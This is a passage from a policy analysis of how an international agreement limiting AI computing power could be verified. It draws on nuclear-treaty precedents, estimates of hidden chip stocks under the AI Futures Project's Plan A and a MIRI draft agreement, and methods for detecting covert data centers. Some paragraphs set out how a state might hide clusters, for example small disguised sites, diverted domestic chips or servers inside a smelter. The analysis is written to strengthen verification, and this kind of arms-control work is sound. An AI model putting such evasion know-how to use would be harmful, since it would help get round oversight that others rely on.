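λ is the chance that the secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the total value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, which is therefore the most the other side could offer as a reward for complying. G is how much better off the cheater is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

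Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 20 and k is 1. The verifier then has to detect at least 31% of unfinished efforts in each period if G is 50, and at least 94% if G is 100. Satellites and spies might achieve 31% but not 94%, so the higher rate would require the suspected state to admit inspectors. But if more access also gives the inspecting side a military advantage, then beyond some level of access that side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. If it reaches that level at a detection rate of 80%, an agreement is possible when G is 50 but not when G is 100.

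This matters for AI because nobody knows how large G is. Daley argues that if a lead in AI brings a lasting and decisive advantage, the leading country will have little reason to accept monitoring. The model also understates the verifier's difficulties because it assumes that monitoring sometimes misses cheating but never raises a false alarm, whereas look-alike data centers would cause many.

Coe and Vaynman support the model with cases in which governments gave up useful agreements to protect other secrets. In the 1930s Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. In Iraq after 1991, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to conceal illegal work, and to the security office that had hidden the weapons programs and also protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while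 the United States was trying to overthrow him, so he had reason to obstruct inspectors even when he had no weapons to hide.

Countries can sometimes reach agreement despite this trade-off. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles, whose mobile launchers could evade satellites by moving at night. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own weapons plants. The final treaty, signed in 1987, allowed continuous monitoring at one plant in each country. The Soviet plant also made a similar-looking permitted missile, so American inspectors used a scanner that could identify the banned type without revealing the permitted missile's technical details.

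This is probably the closest precedent for counting domestically made chips, since the inspectors watched the gate of a rival's own weapons factory. A device at the exit of a packaging plant might similarly count AI chips without revealing anything about phone processors or yield. AI chips would be harder to monitor than weapons, because a worker could carry one out in a bag. Baker also notes that New START, a later US-Russian treaty, dropped this kind of continuous monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

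Domestic production also worsens the trade-off inside data centers. Inspectors who test an Nvidia chip in China learn little that Nvidia's American customers don't already know. Testing an unreleased Huawei chip would show them how advanced China's chip industry is, and repeated visits would show how quickly production is growing. So the measurements that would best help a verifier convert megawatts into computing power are among those the state has most reason to protect.

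### Daley's feedback loop

Daley applies the trade-off to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, a verifier might want data on chip counts, network traffic and how busy the chips were. The same data could show how fast a country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

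He expects these problems to make one another worse. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI analysis can reveal more violations in the same data, but also more secrets, so a cautious state has to consider what future systems might infer from records collected today.

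During the test-ban debate, opponents argued that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Daley notes that the method was real but that its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a compute limit could similarly treat any conceivable hiding place, such as an underground or underwater data center, as proof that no agreement can work.

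Daley proposes monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected state check what they collected. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government. The loop is also a prediction, which nobody has observed in AI negotiations. The 1987 missile treaty is evidence that a narrower instrument can sometimes satisfy both sides, although inspectors needed its scanner for only one simple question at one known plant.

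### How far the comparison with nuclear plants holds

A data center may be easier to find than a modern enrichment plant, judging only by size and heat. Centrifuges use little electricity, so Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow gave off little heat. A cluster of 5,000 H100s in the same tunnels would draw about 6 megawatts and have to release all of it as heat. A nuclear reactor gives off much more heat, but a state can enrich uranium for a bomb without one.

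Undeclared data centers are hard to identify by their power use because many innocent buildings also use 6 megawatts. Only about a dozen countries enrich uranium, and Baker observes that states generally have no peaceful reason to keep a nuclear facility undeclared. But there are thousands of data centers, and a company might fail to declare one through carelessness or to protect a customer.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sort 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how widely armies and businesses use them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so inspectors see relatively few unrelated secrets. States have almost never reached agreements on technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used, such as drones and cyber weapons.

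AI chips seem to belong in that second group, since the same cluster can serve both a bank and an army. Daley is somewhat more optimistic and places large computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology. How well AI chips fit the group depends on what the agreement limits. If it caps a site's total computing power, a verifier only has to recognize an AI data center, but enforcing a cap on training runs means telling apart different uses of identical machines.

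Nuclear inspectors can also look for traces of enriched uranium, because enrichment scatters tiny particles that are very hard to remove. In 2003 the IAEA found such traces at a workshop in Tehran, the Kalaye Electric Company, even though Iran had renovated the building before letting inspectors take samples. An AI cluster leaves no comparable trace once its owner has removed the servers.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 IAEA tools with possible equivalents for AI governance and finds that several do not depend on radioactivity. The most promising is a database that automatically collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day for analysts to review. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without any government's permission. It would provide fewer leads in a country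 that kept its chip sales and building permits secret.

Bomb material, like chips, is easy to move. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon, and that amount would fit in a car. Inspectors deal with this partly by concentrating on the plants that produce the material. The equivalent for AI is the chip factory. Iraq and Iran both tried to escape inspection by building secret production plants. A state that makes its own chips would have little need for a secret factory if inspectors were not allowed into its known ones.

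A data center can also change its purpose much faster than a nuclear plant. A centrifuge plant can switch from reactor fuel to bomb material, but the operator has to process the uranium again, and inspectors can measure the result. A data center operator only has to load different software. A declared site that was running models for customers during an inspection could start a forbidden training run the same evening.

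Speed may be the most important difference at undeclared sites too. Iraq's program stayed hidden for about ten years, but it was still discovered in time because Iraq did not have enough material for a bomb. A hidden AI cluster could finish a large training run in 100 days. Daley cautions that a verifier gets no warning if it discovers the run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. Finding the cluster late would still prevent later runs, but to prevent the first one, the verifier would have to act on a tip while the state was still building the site or bringing in the chips.

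## Estimates of how much computing power could stay hidden

The number of chips a state could divert partly determines how much it could do with a hidden cluster before anyone found it. The most detailed estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit that publishes forecasts and scenarios about AI. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a deal in which the United States and China locate their AI chips and move them to data centers that both sides can audit. The project released the scenario on July 9, 2026, and was still revising the supplements in late September (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*).

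### The Plan A estimate

A supplement on covert projects, quoted by a reader in a discussion of the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, estimates how much of the world's AI computing power China could be hiding when the deal starts. The median is 1.5 million H100e, and the 80% interval runs from 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's total. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, that both governments act competently, and that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation, though it may strongly suspect one.

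The percentages are shares of a much larger world stock of computing power than today's. According to Hamamoto, Plan A equates 0.001% of the world's computing power with about 2,800 H100e, which implies a total of 280 million H100e. With that total, the interval runs from 280,000 to 3.9 million H100e. The AI Futures Project says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

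Hamamoto also describes how the two governments trace chips in the scenario. Companies that bought more than 10,000 H100e declare them first. Within a year, the governments account for the chips of every company that holds more than 2,800 H100e. They still have not found the chips from about 1% of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or because owners took the chips out of service. Satellite images help locate half of these chips, and the governments offer cash and amnesty to anyone who hands in the rest.

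That would be a large improvement on current records. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 account for about 3% of the world's computing power, twice the upper end of the Plan A interval. Most smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centers, where a cooperative Chinese government could find them, but a government that wanted to keep some could leave them off its declaration.

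Other figures for the same plan are easy to confuse with this one. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5% hidden. Hamamoto points out that the main text gives "no more than about 1 percent". Alexander's 1.5% is close to the pessimistic end of the supplement's interval, so it is better treated as a bad case than as the expected amount.

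The supplement treats later detection separately. When the reader objected that 1.5 million H100e was a dangerous amount, one of the authors replied that the figure did not yet account for detection. A project that started with that many chips would still have to keep them secret for years. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e. The authors think the other side would very likely find a project of that size, though they are less sure of this than of their other conclusions.

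For the longer term, they hope for what they call "silver bullet" technologies, mainly reliable lie detectors and ways to audit AI systems without exposing private data. Neither exists in a form that rival governments would trust. The estimate of how many chips China could divert starts from sales records, but the argument that those chips could be found later depends partly on technologies that still have to be developed.

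### Objections to the estimate

The authors can accept some hidden chips because they expect a small project to progress slowly. Their best guess is that an AI developer with a tenth of the computing power would take 6 times as long to get through the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the computing power would take 36 times as long. The ends of the interval give a range of 12 to 64 times. Hamamoto reports that the authors expect this period to last about a year in an unrestricted race. A covert project of that size would then need at least a decade, which agrees with Alexander's account of their conclusion.

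The reader who quoted the estimate was not reassured. If a human brain performs one petaFLOP (10^15 operations) per second, 1.5 million H100e would match at least 1.5 million brains. Estimates of the brain's speed differ by orders of magnitude, so this comparison alone establishes little. The author replied that algorithms spread to covert projects but computing power does not. Plan A therefore holds back algorithms and lets the legal developers grow by adding chips. The reader then asked what would stop a secret project from developing the algorithms everyone else had given up, a question the author's reply does not settle.

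Another critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, argued that limits on giant clusters would fail if researchers published a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware, and wanted governments to restrict the spread of such research. Defenders answered that Plan A already includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks. Another participant doubted that secrecy would keep a deal stable, because both governments would know the efficient method and could run it in secret. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog questioned the assumption that AI will keep using the same kind of hardware. If it doesn't, a register of today's chip types could miss the hardware AI runs on.

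The more important problem for a compute limit is that Plan A lets the declared stock grow enormously. According to Hamamoto, the world has 60 billion H100e by 2034 in the scenario, and 1.5 million hidden ones would be only 0.0025% of that. If the parties instead froze the total at 280 million, the same hidden chips would remain about 0.5% of it. The AI Futures Project suggests studying a version of the plan that limits computing power rather than algorithms, partly because it would be easier to enforce. This version would avoid Tom Davidson's objection that Plan A builds up a huge stock of chips that developers could redirect to dangerous research if the deal collapsed, but it would make each hidden chip more valuable to a cheater.

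### What changes if nobody audits the foundries

Plan A's estimate depends on auditors in the chip factories making sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site. Alexander thinks the chip supply is easy to control because only a few companies design or make AI chips, and he says that similar controls already exist. That is true of foundries that follow US export controls, but no foreign auditor counts chips at SMIC, and China would have to agree to let one in.

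With auditors, a covert project has to live on what it hid before the deal. Those chips age while legal developers install better ones. Without auditors, the state can add new chips every year. If production, the share diverted and the working life of a chip all stay constant, the hidden stock eventually levels off at:

hidden stock = yearly production × share diverted × chip lifetime

As an illustration, if a state makes 1 million H100e a year, diverts 5% of them and uses each chip for five years, its hidden stock grows by 50,000 H100e a year and levels off at 250,000 once the oldest chips start to wear out or become obsolete. The production figure matches Epoch AI's projection of what Chinese high-bandwidth memory could support by 2028, but the diversion rate and chip lifetime are guesses.

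At the 910C's 530 H100e per megawatt, this stock would need about 470 megawatts of IT power, or 660 megawatts in total with an overhead factor of 1.4. With equipment like Abilene's, it would need about 200 megawatts of IT power, or 280 in total. If distributed training let the state link the chips without much loss, they could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in 100 days at 30% of peak speed, which is more than the highest proposed cap on a training run.

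| Yearly production (H100e) | Share diverted | Lifetime (years) | Hidden stock (H100e) | IT power with 910Cs (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 5 | 50,000 | 94 |
| 1 million | 5% | 5 | 250,000 | 470 |
| 1 million | 5% | 10 | 500,000 | 940 |
| 1 million | 20% | 5 | 1 million | 1,900 |
| 12 million | 5% | 5 | 3 million | 5,700 |

A diverted share of 20% is plausible if inspectors rely on the yield the foundry declares. In the earlier example of a plant that declared a 35% yield instead of its true 45%, the hidden chips were about 22% of its real output. As for chip lifetime, the US supercomputing center that replaced 0.45% of its chips a year would have lost about 2% of them in five years. Chips in constant use for training may fail more often, but a state short of chips could keep many of them in use longer than a commercial company would.

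The last row uses the low end of Epoch AI's rough projection for Chinese production in 2030. Chips made then would probably need much less power than the 910C, which would make the row's figure of 5,700 megawatts too high. The row still shows how a stock comparable to Plan A's could build up. If a state diverted 5% of its production and chips lasted five years, it would need to make 6 million H100e a year to sustain 1.5 million hidden ones.

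The formula overstates the hidden stock while production is still growing quickly. If output had doubled every year to reach 1 million a year, the last five years' production would total 1.94 million, and 5% of that would be 97,000. The state would reach 250,000 only after several more years of producing 1 million a year.

If a state hid 5% of its chips, an outside estimate of production would not reveal it, even if the estimate were accurate to within 10%. Estimates for Huawei in 2025 were far less accurate than that.

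### How small the hidden sites could be

A state with 250,000 hidden H100e could put them in 25 sites of 10,000 or 250 sites of 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find most undisguised sites of the larger size, but far fewer of the smaller ones. Some evidence comes from Joshua Clymer's classifier for identifying data centers in satellite images, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites is a very small sample, and a government with better images might do better.

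Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. Ten thousand H100s can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters but need cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of 18,500 square meters or less have a cooling tower, so a tower beside such a small building is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning, which 43% of US commercial buildings also have.

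If the state disguises its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. They try to set an upper limit from chip sales instead. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data, 15.7 million have a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million that could be in a hidden cluster. These figures would not include chips that a domestic manufacturer never reported.

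### Locating chips under MIRI's draft agreement

The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI contains the most detailed plan for finding chips that already exist. Each government would first search its own territory, and the other parties would then check that it had not missed or hidden any chips. The search would start with the largest clusters because they could exceed the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP soonest.

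| Cluster size (H100e) | Deadline for registering it | Time it needs to perform 10^24 FLOP | Methods the draft rates very useful for checking another state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | Declarations, sales records, inspections, satellites, power data, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | Declarations, sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
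| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | Declarations, sales records, inspections, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |
| 16 | Year 2 | 731 days | Declarations, sales records, black-market monitoring, whistleblowers |

For these sizes, each deadline falls just before the cluster could finish a prohibited run. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would need less than three hours, so governments would have to know where the biggest sites were before the agreement began. The draft calls for them to start tracking clusters above 1,000 H100e in advance. The schedule is weak against linked clusters. Ten clusters of 1,000 H100e could finish a run in little more than a day if their connections were good enough, but none would have to register until Day 10.

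The draft also proposes measures for chips that owners might otherwise keep or sell illegally. Governments could buy the chips, or let owners keep title to them in a monitored building and offer cheap electricity in exchange. Governments would also pay for broken chips and certify their destruction, so that nobody could repair them in secret. Inspectors could visit sites with unusual power use, including every aluminum smelter, to make sure that none has become a data center.

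Domestic chip production weakens the draft's use of sales records more than any other part of it. Scher and colleagues reason that even a classified government program will probably have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point. That is sensible for a state that imports from Nvidia, but if a state orders its own manufacturer to deliver chips to a military site, it may control the only record. The draft suggests that governments collect sales records from companies including Huawei and that foreign inspectors check a sample, but those checks would miss any sale left out of the records.

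Monitoring the black market would also do little to find domestic chips. Watching resellers and repair shops could help trace the H100s smuggled into China, which the draft estimates at between 100,000 and 1 million, but a covert project with its own foundry would have no reason to buy from smugglers. The draft therefore relies mainly on inspections and whistleblowers to protect against small sites full of domestic chips.

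### People who know about a site

Building a data center takes many people besides AI researchers. Scher and colleagues mention hardware vendors, operators and cooling installers, any of whom might reveal an undeclared site in an interview. They consider whistleblowers more useful for checking a foreign state than for a government searching its own territory, because foreign inspectors have fewer other sources of information. They also expect an agreement only once many people fear advanced AI, which would give insiders a stronger motive to speak.

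A large workforce makes a secret harder to keep, but how much harder depends on how likely each person is to talk. Suppose 500 people know enough to expose a covert project, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of telling a foreign government. The chance that at least one does so within five years is 92%.

Iraq's nuclear program suggests a much lower rate of leaks. Davis and Kay estimate that it employed about 27,000 people. If they had all worked for ten years, the one defector who revealed the calutrons would represent one leak in 270,000 person-years. At that rate, the 500-person project would have only about a 1% chance of being exposed in five years. Many of the workers probably didn't know what they were building, but counting just the 7,000 scientists raises the chance only to about 4%. The comparison is crude, since other sources may have talked without the public learning of it, and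 the defection came after Iraq had lost a war. Still, a verifier should not assume that a project will leak just because hundreds of people know about it.

Intelligence officers can seek out sources instead of waiting for volunteers. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make human sources more important because, although it will make technical data easy to collect, it will also flood analysts with false information and may make electronic communications less secure. The article acknowledges that AI could also help the other side, since crime-prediction software might predict where an intelligence officer will meet a source. For a verifier, human sources would be most valuable before a site opens, when a tip from a builder could still prevent the first training run.

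### Purchases

Procurement records can reveal a site without the cooperation of the people involved. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, lists Chinese university contracts in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). One, at Minzu University of China, was for a smart-classroom project with a facial recognition server. In a separate investigation of Xinjiang, C4ADS (2026) found that government documents from 2024 and 2025 referred to American and Taiwanese technology across data center projects.

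These cases show that public bodies in China reveal equipment and buyers even in a politically sensitive region, but a covert project might not. A state hiding a cluster could buy through a company that never publishes its contracts. If the chips were domestic, procurement documents would also lack the foreign brand names that interest American investigators.

The project would still need transformers, cooling equipment and network switches. In principle, a verifier could compare manufacturers' deliveries with the equipment at declared sites, as it would with chips. But the illustrative stock of 250,000 H100e on Huawei's chips would need 660 megawatts, less than 3% of the more than 24 gigawatts of Chinese data centers in Everlyn and colleagues' database. Factories, railways and apartment blocks buy transformers too, so a discrepancy of this size would be easy to miss.

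Network equipment is a better clue, because AI chips exchange far more data than the servers in an ordinary data center. A company that claims to run a cold-storage warehouse would have trouble explaining an order for thousands of fast optical links. But China can make most of this equipment itself, out of a foreign verifier's sight.

### False alarms and signals that fail together

As in the earlier example of look-alike sites, most of the buildings that analysts flag will be harmless. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings that use enough electricity for a cluster of 10,000 H100e, and 25 of them are hidden AI sites. If analysts examining satellite images flag 80% of the hidden sites and 5% of the other buildings, they will flag 20 hidden sites and about 499 harmless buildings.

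A second method can shorten this list, but it helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The table compares three possible additions. One also recognizes 80% of hidden sites and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, regardless of what the images showed. Another is a thermal survey that recognizes hidden sites equally well but wrongly flags half of the harmless buildings on the list. The third is a network of informants who identify 20% of the hidden sites but wrongly flag only one harmless building in 1,000.

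| Evidence | Hidden sites flagged | Harmless buildings flagged | Share that are violations | Chance that 20 random inspections find one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images alone | 20 | 499 | 4% | 55% |
| Images and an independent method | 16 | 25 | 39% | over 99% |
| Images and a thermal survey | 16 | 249 | 6% | 73% |
| Images and informants | 4 | 0.5 | 89% | over 99% |

The thermal survey helps so little because analysts flagged many of the harmless buildings for having large cooling equipment, and such buildings usually give off a lot of heat. Satellite images and power records are only partly independent, although Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as independent, because a chemical plant can look suspicious in both. The informants are more useful than the thermal survey, even though they overlook most of the hidden sites, because an informant who has been inside a building knows whether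 it contains servers.

The chance of missing a violation also depends on whether the detection methods fail independently. If five independent methods each had a 30% chance of exposing a covert project, at least one would succeed 83% of the time. If the methods tended to fail together because one disguise could defeat all five, the chance could be as low as 30%. A state that put its servers inside a working smelter might defeat ordinary images, thermal images and power records at once, because the smelter would explain the building, the heat and the electricity use.

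MIRI concludes that its combined methods make it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep a distributed training operation secret. This conclusion is more plausible for a company than for a state that makes its own chips, because the state could falsify sales records, supply the electricity and punish whistleblowers.

The best additions to a verification system are therefore methods that a state would have to defeat in different ways. For underwater data centers, Teague and colleagues suggest small underwater microphones and robotic submarines, which the parties could agree to allow in likely areas. A site deep enough to hide its heat from a satellite might still be loud enough for a microphone to detect. On land, an inspector at the foundry gate would provide the most independent evidence, because disguising a data center would not change the number of chips that had left the foundry.
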